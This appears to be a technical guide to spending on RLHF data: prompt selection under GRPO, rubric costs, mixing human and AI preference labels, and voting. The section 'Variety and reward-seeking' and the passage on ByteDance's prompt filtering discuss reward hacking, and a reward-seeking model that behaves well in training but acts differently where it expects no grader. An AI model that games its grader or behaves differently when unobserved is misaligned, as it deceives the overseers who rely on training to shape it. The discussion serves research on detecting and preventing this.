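In policy optimization, a prompt is useful only if the policy's answers to it earn different scores, since a tied group has no effect under GRPO. Suppose a program grades four answers to each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Medium | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Hard | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

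The team has paid for three prompts and the compute to answer them, but the rewards from only one prompt change the policy.

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
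| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |

Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they push. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads under GRPO: its growth per batch is proportional to the share of answers that show it, multiplied by their average advantage. If the behaviour is "answering correctly", the share is $p$ and the average advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so the growth is proportional to

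$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is 0.5 for a prompt the policy solves half the time, 0.3 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 0.1 at 1% or 99%. A very hard prompt may still be worth keeping, because the policy has more to gain once it starts to succeed.

Exact ties are rare with a reward model, but small gaps cause a different problem. If four answers score 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, GRPO divides by their small standard deviation and gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The best answer is then reinforced more strongly than a right answer to the medium prompt above, even though the gap may be pure noise. A team that uses a reward model should therefore check the spread of the raw scores before training on a prompt.

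### More answers, more prompts or a better scorer

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to find out which parts of RLHF improve with scale. Most of their policies were 9-billion-parameter GLM4 models. They trained these with PPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers per prompt, and enlarged the batches so that every run made the same number of updates.

Going from one answer to four helped most. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The SFT model averaged 50.7% on these benchmarks.

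| Answers per prompt | 9-billion-parameter reward model | 32-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3% | 53.5% |
| 16 | 53.0% | 53.6% |

With the larger reward model, four times as many answers per prompt added 0.1 points. Replacing the small reward model with the large one at four answers per prompt added 1.2 points and needed no new labels. Hou and colleagues recommend four or eight answers. On AlignBench, a test of chat quality in Chinese, 16 answers made the policy clearly worse and the smaller reward model did better, so the table is a guide only for reasoning tasks.

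Hou and colleagues also collected more than 200,000 prompts and tested the policy as it trained on them. Scores on mathematics and coding rose quickly, then hardly moved, while the reward kept climbing. The later prompts evidently added little, but the experiment doesn't show why. The policy may have already learned what it could from such prompts, or, as the researchers suspect, the reward model may no longer have been able to distinguish the policy's better answers from its worse ones.

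With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from policy optimization on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. A large policy starts with higher scores, and its mistakes are probably harder for a smaller reward model to detect. A team that measures the gain from prompts on a small proxy model should expect a smaller gain on the large policy.

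New prompts were more valuable for training the reward model. Hou and colleagues took 11,000 mathematics questions and varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions to each. For instance, a set of 55,000 solutions could have 11,000 questions with five solutions each or 1,375 questions with 40. At equal size, the sets with more questions consistently produced better reward models, and accuracy rose almost linearly as questions were added. The solutions were either right or wrong, so the result may not hold for preferences, but it suggests spreading preference labels over as many prompts as possible.

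### Choosing prompts by reward-model score

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) reports results from adding five million newly collected training prompts to an original one million. The team's 25-billion-parameter policy scored 37.7 on their own test set both with the original million and with all six million.

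To find out why, the team looked at the scores from their reward model, which compared each answer with a reference answer. A score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, meaning that the reward model rated the policy's answer above the reference. When the team read the answers, many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and showed signs of reward hacking. The hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

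They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about 500,000, and added them to the original million. They first adjusted the scores within each subject so that one low-scoring subject couldn't fill the whole selection. On a harder test set, this raised a 150-billion-parameter policy from 34.0 to 35.1. Training on coding and mathematics prompts before the rest raised it to 35.4. The two changes together produced a larger improvement in human evaluation, from 64.4 to 67.6.

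Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the small policy worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. Keeping a larger share also adds more prompts on which the reward model is easy to exploit, and that may matter more than the number of prompts.

The rule needs care with a pass-or-fail checker, because the lowest-scoring tenth may be prompts on which every answer fails. A low score can also mean that the reference is wrong or the prompt is garbled, so someone should read a sample of the selected prompts before training. The selection takes little compute, and Shen and colleagues ran it only on the small model, then used the same prompts for the large one.

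### How few checkable prompts are enough

When a program can grade the answers, the policy can attempt the same question many times without another human judgment, so a small pool of questions can support a lot of training.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program does what its specification requires. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and made about 13 passes over the pool of prompts, for roughly 200,000 checks in all. If each answer was checked once, the pool held only about 1,900 prompts. That was enough to raise the average reward on held-out prompts sharply, to a best value of 0.581 at step 430. After that, the reward on the training prompts kept improving while performance on the held-out ones got worse.

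In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single prompt, a mathematics problem, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems did no better.

That result is a poor basis for planning a budget. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues gave a related Qwen model random rewards, and its accuracy on the same test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Much of the gain on Qwen therefore came from drawing out abilities the model already had, which takes very little data. A team can check whether the same is true of its own model by training on a few hundred prompts before paying for thousands.

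### What people supply when a program can't grade

Even a checkable question usually needs a person to supply the right answer. *CPMobius* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by treating the majority answer among the model's attempts as correct. But if nine of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, training rewards that answer. The method also requires answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for essays or advice.

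One thing a team can buy instead is a reference answer for a judge model to compare against. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the quality of the comparison affected how long training stayed useful:

| How answers were graded | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|
| A program checked the answer | They were still rising at the end |
| A judge model compared it with a known correct answer | About step 2,800 |
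| A judge model compared it with the SFT model's best answer, or a reward model scored it alone | About step 2,100 |

The tasks differed as well as the graders, since known correct answers existed mainly for mathematics and logic. The table therefore doesn't prove that a human-written reference would prolong training on creative writing. A team that has demonstrations can easily test this by holding some out of SFT and using them only as reference answers for grading.

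For open-ended work, rubrics are the most expensive thing people write. *HealthBench* (2025), by Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, illustrates the labour involved, although its rubrics are for testing models, not training them. The team produced 48,562 distinct criteria for 5,000 medical conversations with the help of 262 physicians, nearly ten criteria per conversation.

Few buyers publish what they pay for rubrics, so an estimate has to start from wages. If a physician earns $150 an hour and spends five minutes on each criterion, wages come to about $121 per conversation. If the physician receives 65% of what the buyer pays, each conversation costs the buyer about $187. At the top advertised rate for attorneys, $400 an hour, a rubric that takes three hours would cost the buyer about $1,850, assuming the same 65% share.

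The $187 spent on a rubric would otherwise buy 93 preference labels at $2 each. But the rubric can grade every answer the policy writes to that prompt, which comes to 104 answers at $1.80 each if the policy writes eight answers in each of 13 passes. Whether those grades are as reliable as a person's depends on how well the judge model can apply criteria such as "explains the risk clearly" without giving credit for confident wording.

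At these prices, a team should check whether a prompt is useful before paying for its rubric. Suppose it has 1,000 candidate prompts at $5 each, and the policy's answers clearly differ in quality on 300 of them. Writing rubrics for all 1,000 brings the total to $192,000. If a person first compares two answers to each prompt, at $2 per prompt, and the team orders rubrics only where the answers differ in quality, the total is about $63,000. Screening will miss some useful prompts because two answers are a small sample, but it would have to miss most of them before the team paid more per useful prompt than it would without screening.

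### Variety and reward-seeking

A varied set of prompts should prepare a model for more situations. It may also strengthen habits that nobody intended.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to accompany a high reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait $z$ depends on how the trait varies together with reward $R$:

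$$\Delta\bar z\;\propto\;\text{Cov}(z,R).$$

Training can strengthen a trait that the reward doesn't target. If polite answers happen to be more accurate, a reward for accuracy will make the model more polite. When prompts are varied, a trait that raises the reward on some prompts and lowers it on others tends to cancel out, but one that raises it on all of them keeps getting stronger.

One such habit could be reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader wants and does that. Suppose a shortcut raises reward by 1 on one kind of task and does nothing elsewhere, while reward-seeking raises it by 0.3 on every kind. If the team trains only on that one kind of task, the shortcut earns more reward. If it spreads the same amount of training evenly over ten kinds, the shortcut's average gain falls to 0.1, below the 0.3 from reward-seeking. This comparison assumes that both habits start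 out equally common and that reward-seeking carries over from one task to another.

This worry motivates Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, which develops a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This is dangerous because a reward-seeking model can appear well behaved in training and act differently where it expects a different grader, or none.

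An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, works out when this would happen. In it, each answer either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the model being trained gets better at each approach with use. Improvement in one environment also carries over to similar ones. Reward-seeking comes to dominate once there are enough environments, if it gives better results on average at the start and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills. More environments are needed if reward-seeking is rarer at first.

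The post's author calls some of the assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at the task itself doesn't help a reward-seeker. Readers also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between environments, though it isn't reward-seeking. Variety in environments should strengthen any widely useful skill, including the ones the team wants, so the argument doesn't show which skill will grow fastest.

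Experiments on real models have produced conflicting results about whether reward-seeking grows at all during training. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning can increase it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. Both studies compared stages of training rather than narrow and varied sets of prompts, so neither tested the prediction about variety.

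The best evidence for variety comes from OpenAI, where Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built realistic situations in health, science, education and other fields, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The trained models beat a baseline that used the same compute on more than 80% of the 50-plus alignment benchmarks. OpenAI also reports that the gains extended to fields outside the training data and held up under adversarial pressure.

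Those prompts were chosen to reward good behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety either. But both results fit the covariance argument. Varied prompts spread whatever behaviour the graders consistently reward, whether that is honesty or exploiting a flaw all the graders share. A team that adds new kinds of prompt should therefore vary the graders too, because the policy can exploit a single judge model's weakness on every prompt that model scores. The team should also reserve for testing a few hundred prompts on which pleasing the grader and doing the task lead to different answers. At $5 each, 200 of them cost $1,000.

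### Prompts or more preference labels

In a pipeline with a reward model, the team has to find out whether the prompts or the scores are holding the policy back. Comparing scores on training prompts with scores on similar held-out prompts, and both with human judgments, usually gives the answer:

| What the team sees | Likely cause | What to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every answer succeeds | The prompts are too easy | Harder prompts |
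| Nearly every answer fails | Cold start | Demonstrations, or easier prompts of the same kind |
| The score rises on training prompts but not on held-out ones | The policy has overfitted a small pool | New prompts |
| The score rises on both, but people see no improvement | The reward model is wrong | Preference labels on the policy's latest answers |
| People see improvement on held-out prompts, but users don't | The pool lacks the users' tasks | Prompts from users |

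The share of groups whose answers differ in reward is the easiest warning sign to track, because GRPO already computes everything needed to calculate it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where models wrote lists of numbers for a judge, this share ended between 14% and 43% in some runs and around 70% in others. If a prompt costs $5 and 14% of prompts give a signal, each useful prompt costs about $36. With a learned reward model, the team should count the groups whose scores differ by more than the model's usual error.

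A low share can come from a policy that has lost its variety rather than from the prompts. In that study, the runs with the lowest shares were also those in which the policy had moved furthest from its starting point and its answers had become much alike. To check for this, the team can try the current policy on fresh prompts of the same difficulty. If those answers are also nearly identical, going back to an earlier version of the policy will help more than buying prompts.

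Before buying many more prompts, the team can train one policy on all its current prompts and another on a random half, with the same number of updates. If people can't tell the two policies' answers apart, more prompts of the same kind are unlikely to help. If the policy trained on all the prompts is clearly better, it is worth testing more prompts against more labels at equal cost. For $6,000, the team could buy 1,200 prompts at $5 each or 3,000 preference labels at $2 each. It would then train a policy with each and have people compare the answers.

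## Combining human labels with cheaper ones

An ordinary human preference label costs around $2, while GPT-4o produces one for a fraction of a cent. Crowdworkers who judge quickly without checking facts are another cheap source. A team can use cheap labels for every pair it has, so it only needs to decide which pairs need labels from careful people.

The answer depends on what kind of mistakes the cheap source makes. Random mistakes partly cancel out. If a cheap label is right with probability $q$, its mistakes shrink the average signal by a factor of $2q-1$, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of that factor. As a rough guide, one cheap label is therefore worth

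$$(2q-1)^2$$

careful ones. At 75% accuracy this is a quarter, so ten cheap labels for the price of one careful label are a bargain.

Collecting more AI labels doesn't cancel out mistakes that follow a pattern. If an AI judge always favours the longer answer, a million of its labels will teach the reward model to do the same. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied this mathematically in a setting where AI labels are free, having a person say which of two AI labels is closer to the truth costs one unit of money, and the true label costs more. They show that if true labels make up a negligible share of the data, the estimate can settle on a wrong value however much data there is. The comparisons are worth buying only if they give enough information for their price.

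Their theory covers estimating a quantity, such as a win rate, rather than training a model. A team can have an AI judge every answer, have people judge a random sample, and use the sample to correct the AI's average. If the AI's and people's judgments have correlation $\kappa$, the best correction needs $1-\kappa^2$ times as many human labels as an equally precise estimate without AI. For evenly split yes-or-no judgments, an AI that agrees with people 75% of the time has $\kappa=0.5$ and reduces the number of human labels needed by 25%, while one that agrees 90% of the time reduces it by 64%.

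### Weak labels at a tenth of the price

For training, the best evidence comes from Mallen and Belrose's *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B to answer yes-or-no questions made from standard language benchmarks. The good labels were the benchmarks' own answers, and the weak ones came from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it on weak labels first, then on good labels for different questions. They ended each stage when validation results stopped improving, and counted the validation labels towards the budget.

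The currency was fictitious, with a good label costing $1 by definition and a weak one $0.10. Averaged over five tasks, weak labels alone were best for budgets up to $64. From $256 to $512 a mixture was best, and from $1,024 it was best to buy only good labels. Mallen and Belrose also give detailed results for three of the tasks:

| Budget | Weak labels, share of labels | Weak labels, share of money | Accuracy |
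|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 47% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 4% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture contained roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones. With $1,025, it contained so few weak labels, and so little was spent on them, that the result hardly differs from buying only good labels.

The equal-return rule explains the three ranges. With $64, a team can buy either 64 good labels, which are too few for the model to learn the task, or 640 weak ones, which are right often enough to improve it. After several hundred weak labels, the model has learned nearly all it can from them, including some of the small model's mistakes, so another dollar of weak labels adds little. Good labels can correct those mistakes, so the next dollar is better spent on them. Once the budget covers enough good labels to train the model fully,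 weak labels no longer help.

Changing the price of weak labels barely changed this pattern. Weak labels from a better, 4-billion-parameter model did well alone, which made the mixed range less distinct. Larger strong models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 256 good examples were enough to elicit most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge but were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter model. For GPT-4o mini, ten good examples were enough to reach 92%. A team training a large model can therefore expect to move to good labels at a smaller budget.

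The thresholds are best read as numbers of good labels, because the prices are hypothetical. If an expert label costs $50 and a weak one $5, the mixed range runs from $12,800 to $25,600. The $0.10 price also leaves out the cost of making the weak labeller, which Mallen and Belrose trained on 8,000 correct answers per task. A real team would instead use an existing model or less careful people, whose errors may be harder or easier to correct.

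All the tasks were binary classification, and the strong model probably knew most of the answers already. A preference label is a binary judgment too, so the pattern may carry over to reward models. It is weaker evidence about demonstrations, where a cheap source can make many more kinds of mistakes.

### Predicting which mixture will work

Mallen and Belrose choose how many labels of each quality to buy, but not which questions deserve the good ones. A method called HyPER, which Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes, decides this from the characteristics of each pair, such as the length of the prompt and the similarity of the two answers. It works in four steps:

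1. Take pairs that have both a human label and a GPT-4 label, and build many training sets that use human labels for different subsets.
2. Train a reward model on each set and measure its score on RewardBench.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the score from the kinds of pair that had human labels.
4. Simulate many ways of dividing new pairs between people and AI, and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

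The formula is a quadratic regression. In its simplest form,

$$\text{score}\approx a+\sum_k\big(b_k n_k+c_k n_k^2\big),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of human-labelled pairs with characteristic $k$, and $a$, $b_k$ and $c_k$ are fitted constants. The squared term lets the benefit of human labels level off or reverse. Once the formula exists, step 4 needs no further training runs, so the team can compare thousands of mixtures almost for free.

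Miranda's team built a dataset called MultiPref to fit the formula. The chosen mixture, with about 37% human labels, produced a better reward model than human labels alone, and the team found similar patterns on three existing datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Miranda suggests that AI can handle the simple cases and that people find the most complex ones at least as hard as AI does.

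The 63% saving applies only to later label orders. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as 10,461 pairs with four human labels each, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. At $2 per label, the human labels alone would cost about $84,000. To avoid that cost, a team would have to reuse MultiPref's formula, but its own prompts may need a different one. The formula also predicts performance on RewardBench, the same benchmark used to test it. A label mixture that does well on RewardBench may not train a better policy, since benchmark accuracy is often a poor guide to policy quality.

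### Sending people the AI's probable mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start from the AI's labels instead and look for the ones that are probably wrong. A language model first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The team then calculates, for each pair,

$$\Delta=R(x,\text{AI's winner})-R(x,\text{AI's loser}).$$

A large positive $\Delta$ means that the label fits the pattern of the other labels, while a value near or below zero means that it doesn't, even though the reward model was trained on that label. Suppose the AI usually prefers the more accurate answer but once picked a confident falsehood. The reward model has learned from the other pairs to favour accuracy, so it gives this pair a negative $\Delta$.

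Xu and colleagues sort the pairs by $\Delta$ and treat them differently along the list:

- They keep the AI's labels at the top.
- They reverse the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone, because these contradict the pattern so strongly.
- People label a batch of pairs just above those.
- They leave most of the doubtful pairs out of the next training set.

The team then trained a new reward model on the kept labels and the human ones, usually repeating each human label four times to give it more weight, and started the process again. They ran this on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest. People labeled 6–7% of the full dataset, or about a quarter of the pairs in the sampled part.

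On Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with 6% human labels. On Reddit summaries it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Xu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the SFT model:

| Source of preference labels | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness | Win rate, summaries |
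|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Xu and colleagues considered the original human labels too noisy, so they trained a reward model on them and reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other. They then used the corrected labels as the "human" answers throughout, including in the accuracy test, so the correction changes what the experiment shows.

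After that step, every "human" label matches a reward model's preference. RLTHF therefore had to learn the preferences of a model much like its own, without random disagreement to make this harder. Real annotators would have given noisier labels, particularly on the difficult pairs RLTHF selects. The result shows that the method can find a consistent pattern with few labels, but the claim that 6–7% of the human labels work as well as full annotation still needs to be tested with real annotators.

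The last row of the table is a further reason for caution. On summaries, the original human labels beat GPT-4o's by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error of about 1.5 points on each win rate. A team in that position would gain almost nothing from human labels collected in the usual way.

Even a team that doesn't use RLTHF should give human corrections extra weight when mixing them into a large AI-labelled dataset, and drop the AI labels it doesn't trust. In another RLTHF experiment, with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, five rounds raised accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness data from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.8% when the researchers still bought human labels but neither repeated them nor removed doubtful AI labels. Without these steps, a few thousand corrections can easily have no visible effect.

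Liu and colleagues got a similar result with real annotators while building the Skywork reward models. Filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points over AI judging without such examples. Careful human labels can therefore serve both as training data and as examples for AI judges.

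### A second opinion or a new pair

Careful people are expensive partly because buyers often pay several of them to judge the same item. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the standard analysis. If each annotator is right with probability $p$ and makes mistakes independently, the majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

If annotators are each right 75% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote of three is right 84% of the time and a vote of five is right 90% of the time. Three votes cost three times as much as one, but a team can get the same 84% for less by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. That happens 37.5% of the time, so the average falls to 2.4 labels per pair.

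The same money could buy labels for three different pairs. By the rule of thumb from earlier, three single labels are worth $3\times0.5^2=0.75$ careful labels. One pair with three votes is worth $(2\times0.844-1)^2=0.47$. New pairs are the better purchase if they cost nothing to produce. If each new pair costs $u$ to prepare and each label costs $c$, three votes come out ahead when

$$\frac{0.47}{u+3c}>\frac{0.25}{u+c},$$

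which means that $u$ has to be more than about 1.25 times $c$. With $2 labels, the threshold is $2.50. A team that needs a new $5 prompt for every pair should therefore consider repeated votes, while one that can sample more answers to existing prompts should label each pair once.

Sheng and colleagues tested the choice on 12 ordinary classification datasets with simulated annotators. When preparing an item cost three times as much as a label and annotators were right only 60% of the time, five votes per item beat single labels on nearly every dataset. Repeating labels sometimes worked better even when new items were free. In one case with 60% accuracy, relabelling the same 100 examples beat adding new ones, which the rule of thumb doesn't predict. The classifiers were decision trees, which can easily fit individual wrong labels. New items were better when annotators were 80% accurate and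 there were only 50 examples to start from.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) makes a stronger case for single labels. Its theory favours labelling each item once when annotators are at least 82.5% accurate. In the paper's experiments, this was also best at much lower accuracies, provided the training procedure estimated each annotator's reliability. The procedure trains a model on the raw labels, checks how often each annotator agrees with it, gives more weight to the reliable ones, and trains again. With real crowdworkers' labels for objects in photographs and a fixed budget of 35,000 labels, one label per image gave the best result. The method works only if each annotator labels many items, and it requires a record of who produced each label, which a buyer should request from the vendor.

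Direct tests of whether to label more preference pairs once or fewer pairs several times are hard to find, but one would be easy to run on MultiPref, which has four labels per pair. A team could train one reward model on single labels for about 10,400 pairs and another on three labels each for a third of those pairs, then compare the two. Until someone does this, single labels are a sensible default for training. Repeated labels matter more in a test set, where wrong labels make a good model's correct answers count as errors.

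Repeated votes also work better on selected items. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments with labellers who were right 60% of the time, spreading extra labels evenly gave an average accuracy of 73.7%. Giving them to items where both the existing votes and the model were uncertain gave 79.5%. They warn against relabelling items only because their votes are split, which can waste dozens of labels on a few items and miss items that three people all labelled wrong.

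Extra effort can take other forms. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends having people pick the best of more than two answers when human labels are scarce. The paper states that finding the best of $N$ takes at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, rounded up, but a knockout among eight answers takes seven comparisons over three rounds. Another option is to give one annotator more time and better tools, which helped the Skywork project far more than plain labelling did.

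### Errors that votes can't remove

The 84% figure assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that everyone gets the same fifth of pairs wrong, perhaps because the worse answer sounds more confident, and that each annotator is right 94% of the time on the rest. Each annotator is still right 75% of the time overall, but a majority vote of three is right only 79% of the time, and adding more votes can't raise that above 80%.

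This problem is severe in AI judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority often agreed on a wrong answer.

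Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. For $n$ judges with correlation $\kappa$, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\kappa}.$$

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Even a thousand would be worth less than five, because the formula never exceeds $1/\kappa$. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found even more overlap in a panel from seven model families, using language questions with 100 human labels each.

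Choosing more accurate models may not make their errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models that share a developer or architecture. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes and choose a voting method. Labeling 400 pairs at $2 a label, with a third label only where the first two disagree, would cost about $1,900 and be enough to measure an AI judge's agreement with people to within about 4 percentage points. The team should also check agreement by type of prompt, because careful human labels are most useful where the AI judge is least reliable. An AI that agrees with people 85% of the time overall may do no better than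 chance on medical advice.

### When people really do disagree

We have so far assumed that one answer in each pair is right, but people often want different things. Suppose 60% of users like short answers and 40% like detailed ones. Single labels from randomly chosen users will favour the short answer about 60% of the time, which matches the real split. A majority of three will favour it 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven 75%. Majority labels based on more votes look cleaner but underrepresent the 40% who like detailed answers. If a team buys several votes on a matter of taste, it should train on all of them instead of just the winner.

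The team also has to decide whose labels to buy. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study this question in *Who Should We Listen to More?* for models meant to serve people with different tastes. An AI simulator uses each person's profile to predict which of two answers they would prefer. It is more accurate for some people than for others, so a team that relies on it will represent some people badly. The method allocates a limited number of human labels where they best correct this problem.

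It estimates the value of asking person $i$ about pair $j$ as roughly

$$w_i\,s_{ij}\,(U_i+0.5)^{\tau-1}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance the team gives that person, and $s_{ij}$ is the simulator's expected squared error on the pair. $U_i$ measures how accurately the current labels represent the person, with a maximum of 1, and $\tau$ controls how much priority badly represented people get.

Three larger models help estimate the error. If the simulator gives one answer a 90% chance of being preferred and the larger models average 40%, the expected squared error is

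$$0.4\times0.1^2+0.6\times0.9^2=0.49.$$

If they also say 90%, it is 0.09. The remaining factor gives more weight to labels for people who are badly served. With $\tau=-5$, a label for someone at $U_i=0.75$ counts 1.6 times as much as an equally informative label for someone at 0.85. With $\tau=1$, the two labels count equally.

Ding and colleagues prove that maximizing average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget could have met every group's minimum. Their experiments show that favoring one group can also hurt others. When they doubled the importance of a chosen 10% of people and set $\tau=1$, that group received more than a third of the human labels. Its accuracy measure rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but the average and the results for the worst-served people got worse. With $\tau=-5$, the group still gained about 4 points compared with equal treatment,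 and the average fell by no more than 0.2.

They then trained policies with DPO, using human labels for 20% of the pairs and AI labels for the rest. These policies recovered 75–86% of the gap in average accuracy between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone, compared with 50–59% for the active-selection method BAL-PM. However, the new method led BAL-PM by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, which implies that the whole gap was small, roughly one to two points.

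Changing the priorities made even less difference to the trained policy. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, no accuracy measure varied by more than 0.13 points for people whose labels were in the training data. Choosing informative pairs mattered more than choosing whom to favour. This may be because the researchers picked the favoured 10% at random, so its members shared no particular tastes. A real minority with shared needs might gain more from extra labels.

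The experiment also used synthetic profiles with simulated preferences instead of real people. In a small test, 13 human raters ranked answers by how well each suited a profile. On average, the method's answers ranked about the same as those from training on all the correct labels, but training on all the correct labels produced the top-ranked answer more often, 38% of the time compared with 27% for the method.

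A team without profiles or a simulator can still decide how to divide its labels among groups. Suppose it buys 1,000 labels to learn which of two styles people prefer, and its users fall into two groups, the smaller making up 10% of the total. If the team divides the labels in proportion, the smaller group gets 100, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for the majority. If each group gets 500, both margins are about 4. The team can then weight the results by each group's share of users when it trains one model for everyone, or keep the results separate if it can offer each group the style it prefers.
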